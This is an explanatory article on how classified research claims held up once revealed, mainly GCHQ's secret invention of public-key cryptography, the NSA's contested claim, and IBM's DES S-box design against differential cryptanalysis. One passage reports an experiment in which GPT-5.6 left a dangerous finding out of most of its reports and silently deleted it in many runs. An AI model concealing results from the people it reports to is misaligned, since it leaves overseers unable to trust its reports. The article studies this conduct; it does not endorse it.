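# The track record of classified and secret research claims once they were revealed

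## What counts as a secret research claim and how one gets tested

A secret research claim is a statement that a research result exists or works, made by someone who keeps the evidence from outsiders. Governments have made such claims about weapons and codes, companies about their products, and research groups about findings they thought too dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't check these claims when they are made. But the facts behind some have since come out, often after decades, and for those claims we can ask how often the result was real.

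How a secret research claim gets tested depends a good deal on what the speaker claimed. In an *existence claim*, the speaker says they have discovered or built something, often before anyone else. In 1997, for example, the British government said its cryptographers had been the first to invent public-key cryptography, a way to encrypt messages without sharing a secret beforehand. A *performance claim* is about how well a hidden method or device works or will work, such as a defence ministry's announcement that its new laser will destroy missiles a hundred kilometres away. An *assurance claim* is that a hidden design is secure or safe, as when a telephone maker promises callers privacy through a scrambling method it will not publish. An *outsider's claim* comes from someone with no part in the hidden programme, as when an intelligence service reports that a rival state is making nerve gas.

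The burden of proof varies with the claim. One specimen or dated notebook can settle an existence claim, while a performance claim needs tests under the conditions the speaker had in mind. Assurance claims are harder to prove because they predict that something will not happen. A single successful attack disproves such a claim, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws a similar distinction within AI research: most of the field shows what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. Outsiders usually reason from fragments of information, so their claims can be badly wrong even when nobody has lied.

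Real announcements mix these kinds of claims. Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The news report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources. The claim about power has already had a public test of sorts. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that helped produce it. The safety claim is that the models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and outsiders mostly have to take the sources' word for it.

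### Why research stays hidden

The motive for secrecy matters because withholding a result counts against it only to the extent that people with bad results withhold more often than people with good ones. If both groups would keep quiet, an outsider can't infer from the secrecy whether a result is good.

National security comes fairly close to that neutral case. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set the rules for classified information, allowed officials to classify a document only if they expected its release to damage national security and it fell into one of eight categories. These included weapons, cryptology, scientific matters related to security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and installations. It makes sense to cover both vulnerabilities and capabilities, since an enemy gains from learning either that a weapon works or that it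 doesn't. But this makes a classification stamp poor evidence of whether a secret weapon works.

Commercial secrecy is more one-sided. Firms routinely hide good processes from competitors, but they also have a reason to hide tests that went badly and every reason to publicise tests that went well. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), a company can publish a product's real benefits and leave out the harms, as tobacco companies did, without fabricating anything, and outsiders without access to internal records will find this very hard to detect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the same concern about AI companies, which may be reluctant to release stress tests that point to weak safeguards.

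Institutions also keep research secret to avoid embarrassment, though they seldom give that as their reason. The best-documented example comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a US federal inquiry of the 1990s. Doctors working with the wartime atomic bomb project had injected plutonium into patients to learn how the body retains and excretes it. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, a medical officer of the project, recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, arguing that it revealed only what the rules already allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body, took over the project a few weeks later. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* reports that a declassification officer there refused to release the report, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. In July 1947 a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory asked again, noting that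 laboratory directors saw no harm to the national interest. The commission still refused. A fuller report, written in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971.

The data in that fuller report were sound enough to become the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures. The commission was hiding how the doctors had got them. None of the seventeen injections met the rules it laid down in 1947, which called for written evidence of consent and some prospect of benefit to the patient. So when an institution hides a result out of embarrassment, that does not show the result is false, but it should change how an outsider interprets the absence of bad news from that institution.

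The 2009 order forbade officials to classify anything in order to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. Such a rule is hard to enforce because outsiders usually cannot check either the stated reason for secrecy or the result itself. US defence agencies can, for instance, have the Patent Office put a private inventor's application under a secrecy order. In 1980, a committee of the U.S. Congress found that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate. More than half a century ago, a Defense Department advisory committee warned that overclassification had "reached serious proportions". The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* quotes this warning and observes that similar complaints continue.

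Other researchers withhold a true result because they fear what people would do with it. This problem is usually called an *information hazard*, the term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined for a risk of harm from spreading true information (*Information Hazards*, 2011). The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a bare idea. Bostrom noted that showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, sometimes makes it more likely that somebody else will manage it. He also noted that a visible attempt to conceal an idea can persuade a rival that it is worth pursuing.

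A researcher who thinks the bare idea is dangerous would often do best to say nothing, because announcing a secret result in public can give the idea away. Saying "We have it, but we can't show you" makes most sense when the danger is in the details, so an outsider can at least ask whether the hazard described fits what the speaker has chosen to reveal.

Some findings are kept completely secret. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard saw how a nuclear chain reaction could work, and in 1934 he patented the idea in secret to keep it from spreading. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) uses this episode to introduce an experiment on AI models. Each model was told that it was a research agent with a major new finding, and that its reports often leaked to the military. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the runs it deleted the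 result without reporting it. Other models rarely deleted anything. Secrecy as thorough as GPT-5.6's leaves no claim to check, so the finding never enters a track record.

Information hazards are the main reason the question arises in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. An insight into how to make an advanced system safe may also help someone build a dangerous one sooner, so some groups withhold research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its results internal by default. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, for fear of speeding up progress. Such secrecy may become more common. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence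 Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Readers then have to decide how far to trust results that are described but not shown. Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for "selective opacity". But outside checks seem uncommon in the open literature too. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though ten papers read by one person are thin evidence.

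### How secrets come open

Sometimes the holder of a secret chooses to reveal it. *Declassification* is the official release of documents that had been legally secret. Under the Obama administration's order, officials had to set a declassification date when they classified a document, normally within ten years and at most 25, with exceptions for confidential human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Declassification is valuable because it can produce papers written at the time, but the agency often has a say in which ones come out and when. In a *planned release*, the holder announces in advance the date or condition for releasing the evidence. For hazardous safety research, Navaie recommends disclosing the restriction and its rationale now and publishing the material when the risk has fallen. An author can also publish a *commitment*, a string of characters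 that fixes the hidden statement so that nobody can alter it undetected before the reveal.

Outsiders can also test a secret claim without the holder's help. In *independent rediscovery*, someone else finds the same result, which shows that the result is real but not that the secret holder ever had it. *Reverse engineering* means working out a hidden design from the finished product. It provides some of the best evidence because it doesn't depend on the holder's cooperation, but outsiders need access to the product, which they can get for a cipher inside a mobile phone but not for a weapon in a guarded laboratory.

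An *audit* gives selected examiners access to records and people, and its value depends on what they see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of disclosure by AI companies, from bare assertions about internal tests to full reports and transcripts. Transcripts let evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results. They can also contain hazardous details, which companies might redact, restrict to evaluators with strong security, or protect with nondisclosure agreements. In each case the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement if the auditor is independent. An *inspection* involves going to the site and looking at the equipment. If inspectors find nothing, that result covers only the places they looked.

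*Lawsuits and leaks* make public papers that the holder never meant to release. Lawyers and leakers tend to select the papers that help their case. Under the 2009 order, unauthorised disclosure did not by itself declassify anything, so officials could still decline to confirm a leaked document that was already public.

Once the evidence is out, there are four possible outcomes. A claim has *held up* if the evidence supports it as the speaker originally put it. It has *held up in part* if, for example, the device existed but worked less well than promised, or the discovery was genuine but someone else had made it earlier. It has *failed* if the evidence contradicts it or there was nothing behind it. It is *still undecided* if too little evidence has come out or competent people interpret it in incompatible ways. The original wording counts because speakers tend to soften a claim once it runs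 into trouble. A sincere claim can still fail, as when an engineer honestly believed in a laser that never worked.

These outcomes cover only the secret claims that were revealed, which are not a fair sample of all secret claims. Agencies are more willing to declassify successes than failures, while people who sue for disclosure are usually looking for failures. Because of this *selection effect*, the share of revealed claims that held up can be higher or lower than the *base rate*, the share of all secret claims that are true, depending on how the claims were revealed.

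### Ciphers and keys

Much of the best evidence comes from cryptography, partly because anyone with the right mathematics can test a cipher once they have it. A *cipher* is a method for scrambling messages, and a *key* is the value that controls the scrambling. For example, a simple cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and that number is the key. With a key of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and a friend who knows the key moves each letter back by 3 to read it. This cipher is easy to break because an eavesdropper has only 25 keys to try. Good modern ciphers have so many possible keys that nobody could try them all.

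In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system being used." One practical reason is that users can change a stolen key in moments, but replacing a cipher in millions of devices takes years. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, grant that hiding a well-built design may slow attackers down, but they object to relying on it, since a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it. They also cite the security researcher Bruce Schneier's caveat that openness helps only if people study the code and the developers fix what they find. Users of an unpublished cipher have to trust that its designers made no serious mistake and put in no *backdoor*, a deliberate weakness that lets those who know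 of it get in.

With the letter-shifting cipher, both friends need the same key, and they have to agree on it where an eavesdropper can't hear. *Public-key cryptography* removes that difficulty by using two keys, one for scrambling, which can be public, and one for unscrambling, which has to stay private. It is a little like handing out open padlocks. Anyone can snap one shut on a box, but only the person who holds the key can open it.

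RSA, the best-known scheme of this type, works with remainders. In a toy example, the owner multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33, and publishes 33 along with a scrambling number, 3. To send the message 4, a stranger computes 4³, which is 64, divides it by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner has a private number, 7. Raising 31 to the 7th power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the message. To find the 7, the owner subtracted 1 from each prime, multiplied the results, 2 × 10, to get 20, and looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 back into 3 and 11 could find the 7 the same way. Splitting 33 is easy, but the primes in common use are about 300 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split the product of two primes that size on an ordinary computer.

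## Declassified papers: who invented public-key cryptography first

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is named after them, in a memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These five had the credit for two decades. In December 1997, the British signals intelligence agency, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), began putting papers on the web to show that three of its staff had found the same things earlier and kept them secret.

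This is an unusually simple existence claim. The papers are short and mathematical, so anyone who can follow them can check whether the methods work. In 1997, though, outsiders couldn't tell whether the dates on the papers were genuine.

### Ellis's proof that it could be done

In the 1960s the armed forces had to distribute vast quantities of secret keys before they could exchange secret messages. This seemed unavoidable, because without a shared secret, an eavesdropper who heard everything transmitted would know as much as the recipient. James Ellis, a cryptographer at CESG, the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications, thought so too until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. His paper *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes the report's method for securing a phone call. The recipient feeds loud noise into the line while the caller speaks.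 Anyone tapping the line hears the noise, but the recipient knows exactly what it was and can subtract it, so the caller needs no key. The method had obvious practical drawbacks, but it showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Ellis saw that this was possible because the recipient took part in the scrambling.

Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same thing could work for digital messages, and he needed only a few minutes to prove that in principle it could. *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) starts from the fact that any cipher machine is equivalent to a huge look-up table, which lists the output for every possible input. If he could specify tables with the right properties without contradiction, he would have shown that such a machine was logically possible.

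Ellis used three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and assumed that the eavesdropper has copies of all of them. In a small version with the numbers 1 to 4, M1 lists those numbers in random order. The recipient secretly picks 3, finds 1 in the third position of M1 and transmits the 1. M2 contains a separate scrambled list for each number the recipient might transmit. List 1 turns the messages 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 4, 1 and 2, so to send the message 4, the sender transmits 2. M3 contains the reverse of each list in M2, filed under the recipient's secret number instead of the transmitted one. The recipient looks up 2 in list 3 of M3 and reads 4.

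The eavesdropper has heard the 1 and the 2 but doesn't know which list in M3 to use. They can search M1 for the secret number that produces 1, or search list 1 of M2 for the message that produces 2. This is quick with four entries, but Ellis had in mind 100-bit numbers, which give about 10³⁰ possibilities. A machine making a billion billion tries a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and there is no shortcut because the entries are in random order.

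Ellis himself raised the objection that he was treating 2¹⁰⁰ tries as out of the question for the eavesdropper while giving the legitimate users a table with 2²⁰⁰ entries. He answered that nobody would ever build the tables, which only showed that suitable functions exist. Since an enormous number of functions would do, he saw some hope that one of them had a compact formula. He said his result had "only the status of an existence theorem". His own attempts at a practical method had failed, and he warned that the gap between showing something to be possible and doing it can be immense.

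### Cocks finds a formula

Finding a method took almost four years. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 with a mathematics degree from Cambridge, and he had one by 20 November. Cocks (1973) describes it in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver picks two primes, P and Q, such that P does not divide Q − 1 and Q does not divide P − 1, and transmits their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and transmits the remainder.

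If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. To send the message 3, the sender computes 3³⁵, which is 50,031,545,098,999,707, divides it by 35 and transmits the remainder, 12.

To unscramble the 12, the receiver works with each prime separately:

- For the prime 7, the receiver needs a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 5 and divided by 6 (which is 7 − 1). That number is 5, since 5 × 5 = 25. Then 12⁵ is 248,832, which leaves 3 on division by 7.
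- For the prime 5, the receiver needs a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 4 (which is 5 − 1). That number is 3, since 7 × 3 = 21. Then 12³ is 1,728, which leaves 3 on division by 5.

The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 in both cases is 3, which is the message. The method works because the remainders of successive powers repeat. When 3, 3², 3³ and so on are divided by 7, the remainders repeat every six steps. Together, the sender and receiver raise the message to the power 35 × 5, or 175, which is 29 full cycles of six plus one step, so the remainder is 3 again.

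An eavesdropper who could split 35 into 5 and 7 could do all this too. Cocks estimated that splitting N takes about N^¼ steps, while scrambling takes roughly the square or cube of the number of digits in N. For a 100-digit number, splitting would take roughly 10²⁵ steps and scrambling about a million.

RSA differs in two small ways. Its users can choose the scrambling number, which in Cocks's scheme is always N. With the primes 5 and 7, an RSA user could publish 5 as the scrambling number instead of 35. When N has 600 digits, raising a message to a small power is much quicker than raising it to the power N. RSA in its original form also unscrambles in a single calculation. Given 35 as the scrambling number, it produces the private number 11, and 12¹¹ also leaves 3 on division by 35. Cocks's two smaller calculations are faster, and RSA's users later adopted the same short cut. Ellis called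 the two algorithms "variants of the same method", and that seems right, because Cocks's scheme is RSA with the scrambling number fixed at N.

### Williamson's two schemes

Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, came up with a different scheme within a couple of months. The scheme in Williamson (1974), *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second lock and posts it back, the sender takes off the first lock and posts it again, and the recipient takes off the second. Nobody sends a key. Each person locks the message by raising it to a secret power, and they can undo these powers in any order. The drawback is that every message takes three trips.

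He later found a neater way and described it in August 1976 in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976). Two people agree in public on a base and a divisor, say 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4, divides 3⁴ by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The other secretly picks 6 and sends 15, the remainder of 3⁶. The first then raises 15 to the power 4, the second raises 13 to the power 6, and after dividing by 17 both get a remainder of 16. They can now use 16 as the key of an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 13 and 15, but with large numbers there is no known quick way to work out the key from them. Diffie and Hellman published this exchange in November 1976, and it is named after them.

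The 1974 scheme uses the same kind of mathematics as the Diffie-Hellman exchange, but the exchange itself first appears in a British paper dated August 1976, which greatly shortens the British lead. Accounts of the affair tend to conflate the two schemes. For example, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) describes the 1974 invention as remarkably similar to Diffie-Hellman.

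| Idea | Secret paper | Public paper | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6.4 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | about 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 3 months |

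Cocks's lead would be about 4.2 years if measured to RSA's journal publication in February 1978. But these figures slightly overstate the British lead, because they compare the date of an internal British paper with the date of an American publication. The Americans had drafts too, including a file saved on a Stanford computer in February 1976 that describes paired public and private keys.

A few months hardly matter for Ellis and Cocks, but Williamson's key exchange was ahead by only that much. Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of the exchange long before he wrote it down. That may well be true, since Williamson called his 1976 note "much-delayed", but no earlier paper has come out. By the time of that note, Diffie and Hellman had presented their general idea at a conference, and they reached their version of the exchange at about the time Williamson was writing.

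### Were the papers genuine?

In 1997 GCHQ published retyped versions of the original documents, and CESG would not produce the originals when people asked. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Campbell (1999) reported in *Going to war over prime numbers*. Historians need to know that nobody has changed the wording or the dates. A web reprint of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) pointed readers to doubts raised by Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. Anderson suggested that officials might have altered the papers during declassification, perhaps to credit them to CESG and keep GCHQ's name out of them.

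Two of the papers also seemed to disagree about how much data Cocks's method transmits. Williamson wrote in 1974 that his own method transmits three bits for every bit of message and that Cocks's transmits two, but in Cocks's note as GCHQ released it, the scrambled message is about as long as the original. Williamson may have seen a fuller version, but a simpler explanation is that he counted the data sent in both directions, as he did for his own method. By that count, the two people in the worked example sent two numbers, 35 and 12, to convey one, the 3. The ratio is therefore two to one if the receiver sends a new N each time, although Cocks pointed out that a single N could be used for many messages.

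The retyped papers contain errors. In Williamson's 1976 note, a small computer takes 25 "ms" per basic operation and completes some 13 million of them in about five minutes. At 25 milliseconds each, they would take 91 hours, so he must have meant microseconds, and someone must have typed "m" for "µ". Errors like this, which look like careless copying, show why Field wanted the originals.

She eventually got some of them. In March 2016, GCHQ's director gave a speech on encryption at MIT, and the agency released scans of two reports Ellis wrote in 1970 (The Register, *GCHQ*, 2016). It also released a scan of Cocks's note, apparently a copy of a copy. The retyped texts match the scans apart from formatting and typing errors. The scan of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* is marked SECRET on its pages and has a CESG report number on the front, so Anderson's theory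 about a change of name doesn't fit that paper. Williamson's papers were not among the scans.

Scans of the papers can't prove when they were typed. The best evidence for the dates comes from the files of another agency, the US National Security Agency (NSA). On 15 October 1976 an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, wrote a memo assessing the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work. He cited Williamson's secret 1974 paper, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. Williamson's paper cites both Ellis's report and Cocks's note of November 1973. If Arenth had the same text that GCHQ later released, Cocks's method was on paper by October 1976, almost six months before the RSA memo. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points out that an internal NSA review also cited all three men in 1986, eleven years before the release.

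The NSA works closely with GCHQ, so it is not a neutral source. But Arenth was writing for colleagues who might need to act on what he told them, and he had no obvious reason to invent a British paper. The cryptographer Matt Blaze offers a little outside evidence. When Blaze (1997) passed on the news of the release in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, he mentioned that he had occasionally heard intelligence people use Ellis's term, "non-secret encryption".

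Diffie had also heard rumours. According to a classified memo Ellis wrote in September 1982, Diffie went to Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, took him to a pub and asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. "That is what you did," Ellis recorded himself answering. "Who said I did?" *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) gives a franker version, in which Ellis told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did". Bomgardner's summary of the memo contains no such admission, but Ellis was unlikely to report one to the people who had warned him about Diffie. Campbell found that by 1999 Diffie accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel, and that other leading cryptographers thought the claim correct in substance.

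GCHQ's claim to have come first held up for the general idea of public-key cryptography and for the method now called RSA. It held up only in part for key exchange, because Williamson had the method but the papers don't show that he had it significantly earlier than the researchers who published it.

### What GCHQ had not done

The most important thing missing from the British papers is the *digital signature*, a way to prove who sent a message, which online commerce depends on. In the RSA example with 33 as the public product, the owner publishes 3 and keeps 7 private. To sign the message 4, the owner raises it to the 7th power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the power 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4 again. Only someone who knows the 7 could have produced that signature. Diffie and Hellman proposed signatures in 1976.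 Cocks's mathematics would have allowed them, but neither he nor his colleagues mentioned them. In December 1977 Ellis was still reporting that many people at work feared impostors might make non-secret encryption unusable. He also conceded that nobody in the secret world had anticipated another family of public methods, based on the knapsack problem, though these turned out to be weak.

GCHQ did not use its discovery of public-key cryptography. Campbell reports that by 1999 CESG was selling a public-key email system that drew nothing from the 1970s work. By 1986, American engineers had RSA, which they got from the open literature, in sealed monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan.

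Schneier concludes that the British found the mathematics but never understood its significance, and in particular did not see it as a way to distribute keys. The papers support him on digital signatures, but he is wrong about keys. Ellis began his 1970 report with the burden of sending secret keys, and he named remote key setting as "one very profitable use" for a working system. Williamson designed his 1976 exchange to produce a key.

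They lacked confidence. Williamson admitted in 1976 that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he couldn't prove that his method was secure. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, and he regretted that he couldn't follow the new research on computational complexity, the study of how much work a calculation needs. An academic could have written to the leading experts. The NSA had doubts too, and around 1980 it was telling its staff that keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, that senders could not unscramble their own messages to check them, and that a fast way of factoring might exist even though nobody had found one. Some of these objections were fair, and the last still has no complete answer, but hundreds of people were working on them in open research.

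Secrecy also seems to have distorted the insiders' view of their rivals. Diffie and Hellman presented their general idea in June 1976 without a practical method. Bomgardner recounts that Ellis assured his colleagues in a classified paper in July that the Americans had little idea how to find one, but the Americans had one about a month later.

The claim that GCHQ invented public-key cryptography first is true, but a reader in 1997 could easily have inferred too much from it. The agency had a correct theorem and a workable method, but the handful of people involved weren't sure whether to trust it.

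### The NSA's claim to have been earlier still

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, said publicly that his agency had discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. He offered no evidence, and accounts differ on the date he claimed. According to Campbell, Inman put the discovery in the early 1970s. *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) reports a lecture in which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin said Inman had claimed to be a decade ahead of Diffie and Hellman, which would mean the mid-1960s.

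A second NSA man, retired chief cryptographer Jim Frazer, gave more detail at a colloquium in 1993. He said that the basis for the NSA's invention of public-key cryptography was National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160). President Kennedy signed this order in June 1962 to put electronic locks (permissive action links) on American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without authority from Washington. Gus Simmons, a weapons-security specialist whose retirement the colloquium was marking, nodded vigorously. But five minutes earlier, Simmons had told the audience that he first learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*, even though he worked on the kind of system for which the NSA had supposedly invented it.

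Frazer had named a document, so his claim could be tested. Blaze asked the Kennedy Library for the memorandum, and the library had it declassified along with a supporting paper by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that most of the text arrived intact and that nothing in it even hinted at public keys. (This hasn't stopped the order from acquiring a reputation: Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* introduces a transcript of it as evidence that the NSA was first.)

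Bellovin still thinks the claim may have some merit, mainly because of the word "deter". In a sentence that officials left visible in the middle of a censored passage, Wiesner wrote that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons". Bellovin reasons that a lock prevents use, whereas deterrence relies on people expecting to be found out, so Wiesner may have wanted a record of who gave the order to fire that the person could not later deny. Digital signatures provide this, and the British had not invented them. Bellovin adds that engineers also had to get keys into the weapons, that the NSA strongly disliked sending keys unencrypted, and that public-key methods would have solved that problem too.

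A plainer reading of "deter" than this ingenious one is that a soldier may not bother to attack a weapon with a strong lock. Bellovin himself found no requirement for public-key cryptography in the locks and no sign that they used it. Their codes have six or twelve digits, far too few for any known public-key method, since any computer can factor a twelve-digit number instantly. Half the locks were still mechanical in 1981. Engineers did not build a prototype with public keys until the late 1980s, and nobody deployed it.

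Supporters of the claim have also pointed to the STU-III, a secure American telephone that relied on public keys. They argue that if the NSA began designing it in the mid-1970s, the agency must have trusted the mathematics by then. But Diffie dated the start of the project to 1983, and even if it began in 1975, the NSA could have learned the idea from the British.

Papers the NSA has released since then make the claim look weaker. Arenth's 1976 memo credits Williamson with originating the version based on powers and remainders. In the training material from around 1980, the NSA told its staff that a British colleague had proposed the idea five years before the American academics, and that both agencies had studied it ever since. The same material lists as a drawback of public-key systems that anyone can send a message under a false name. That would be an odd thing to write if the NSA had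 invented digital signatures in the 1960s to deal with that problem. The history centre's article on Diffie, written after he entered the NSA's Hall of Honor in 2020, credits GCHQ with the secret discovery and does not mention an earlier American one.

None of this rules the claim out. The NSA also keeps secrets from its own staff, especially about nuclear weapons, so a small group might have had the idea without the rest of the agency knowing. Parts of Wiesner's paper are still classified. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, wrote in 1979 of ideas formerly known "(as we suppose) only to us", where "us" could mean the NSA alone or the NSA and GCHQ together. The same ambiguity may explain Inman's statement. If he said "early 1970s", as Campbell reports, he could have meant the British discovery, which his agency had treated as its own secret for years.

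The NSA's claim is still undecided, though the evidence leans against it. GCHQ has dated papers that describe the methods in enough detail for an outsider to follow. The NSA's evidence consists of two officials' recollections and an order about weapon locks. Frazer's account needs a technical paper from the 1960s to support it, and none has surfaced.

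## Unexplained choices in public encryption standards, later explained by outsiders

The NSA's claim to have invented public-key cryptography first is hard to test because there is little to examine, whereas outsiders can study encryption standards in detail. When the US government adopts a cipher for general use, it normally publishes the whole design so that banks and software companies can build it. Skipjack was an exception, because the NSA classified its design. On four other occasions, the NSA shaped a published standard but kept its reasons secret, so users had to trust that it had their security in mind.

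That amounts to an assurance claim, even where nobody at the NSA said so. In each case, outsiders worked out what the choice did or where it came from, between about one and 26 years later.

### The S-boxes in the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The resulting cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the selection and asked the NSA for advice. The bureau published the cipher but not the rules IBM had used to design the cipher's most important parts, eight look-up tables called S-boxes. Many people suspected that the tables hid a backdoor.

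DES splits a 64-bit message into two halves and scrambles them in sixteen rounds. Each round combines one half with part of the key using *XOR*, which writes 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. It then runs the result through the S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four in an irregular way, and uses the output to alter the other half. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could recover the key by solving a set of simple equations.

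*Differential cryptanalysis* is an attack on that irregularity. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages and studies how the difference between the messages in each pair changes during encryption.

A toy cipher for three-bit messages XORs the message with a first secret key, looks up the result in an S-box, and XORs the output with a second secret key. The attacker knows the S-box and can have any message encrypted. From one message and its encrypted form, the attacker learns nothing about the first key, because for every possible first key there is a second key that would give the same result.

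So the attacker sends two messages that differ only in the last bit, 010 and 011. The first key alters both in the same way, so the two S-box inputs also differ only in the last bit, whatever the key is. The second key drops out of the comparison for the same reason. The attacker can't see the S-box outputs but can see the difference between them, and this S-box produces only two differences:

| S-box inputs | S-box outputs | Difference between outputs |
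|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 011 and 110 | 101 |
| 010 and 011 | 000 and 101 | 101 |
| 100 and 101 | 111 and 001 | 110 |
| 110 and 111 | 100 and 010 | 110 |

Suppose the keys are 110 and 011. The S-box inputs are then 100 and 101, the outputs are 111 and 001, and the attacker receives 100 and 010, which differ by 110. According to the table, this difference occurs only when the S-box inputs start with 1. The attacker's messages started with 0, so the first key must start with 1, and the attacker has learned one bit of the key from one pair of messages.

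With sixteen rounds, the attacker can't see the differences in the middle. They choose a starting difference, predict the most likely difference after each round, and encrypt pairs until one follows the whole prediction. Such a pair reveals key bits much as in the toy cipher. The number of pairs the attacker must encrypt depends on how rare these pairs are, and that depends on the S-boxes. In the first S-box of DES, for example, inputs that differ by 110100 produce outputs that differ by 0010 in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, compared with 2 if the output differences were spread evenly.

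### What IBM knew in 1974

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988 and published it in the early 1990s. The attack worked surprisingly badly against DES. Coppersmith, who had helped design the cipher's S-boxes, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He disclosed that IBM's team had known the technique by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed DES to resist it.

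One of IBM's rules was that no output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that the attacker's prediction passes through multiplies its chance of success by at most a quarter. Other rules forced almost every prediction to pass through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. The attacker's best remaining plan was to disturb three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The designers had foreseen this too, and they arranged the S-boxes to make it as unlikely to work as they could. In the finished cipher, all three S-boxes behave as the attacker needs with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234.

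Biham and Shamir found ways to skip the first and last rounds, so their prediction has to hold for only twelve rounds, and the three S-boxes must produce the predicted result six times. The probability is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which matches their estimate of 2^47.2 chosen messages. Even 2⁴⁷ messages of 8 bytes each come to 2⁵⁰ bytes, or about 10¹⁵. Encrypting them at a megabyte per second would take about 36 years, and it would have to be done on the victim's own machine, since no other has the key.

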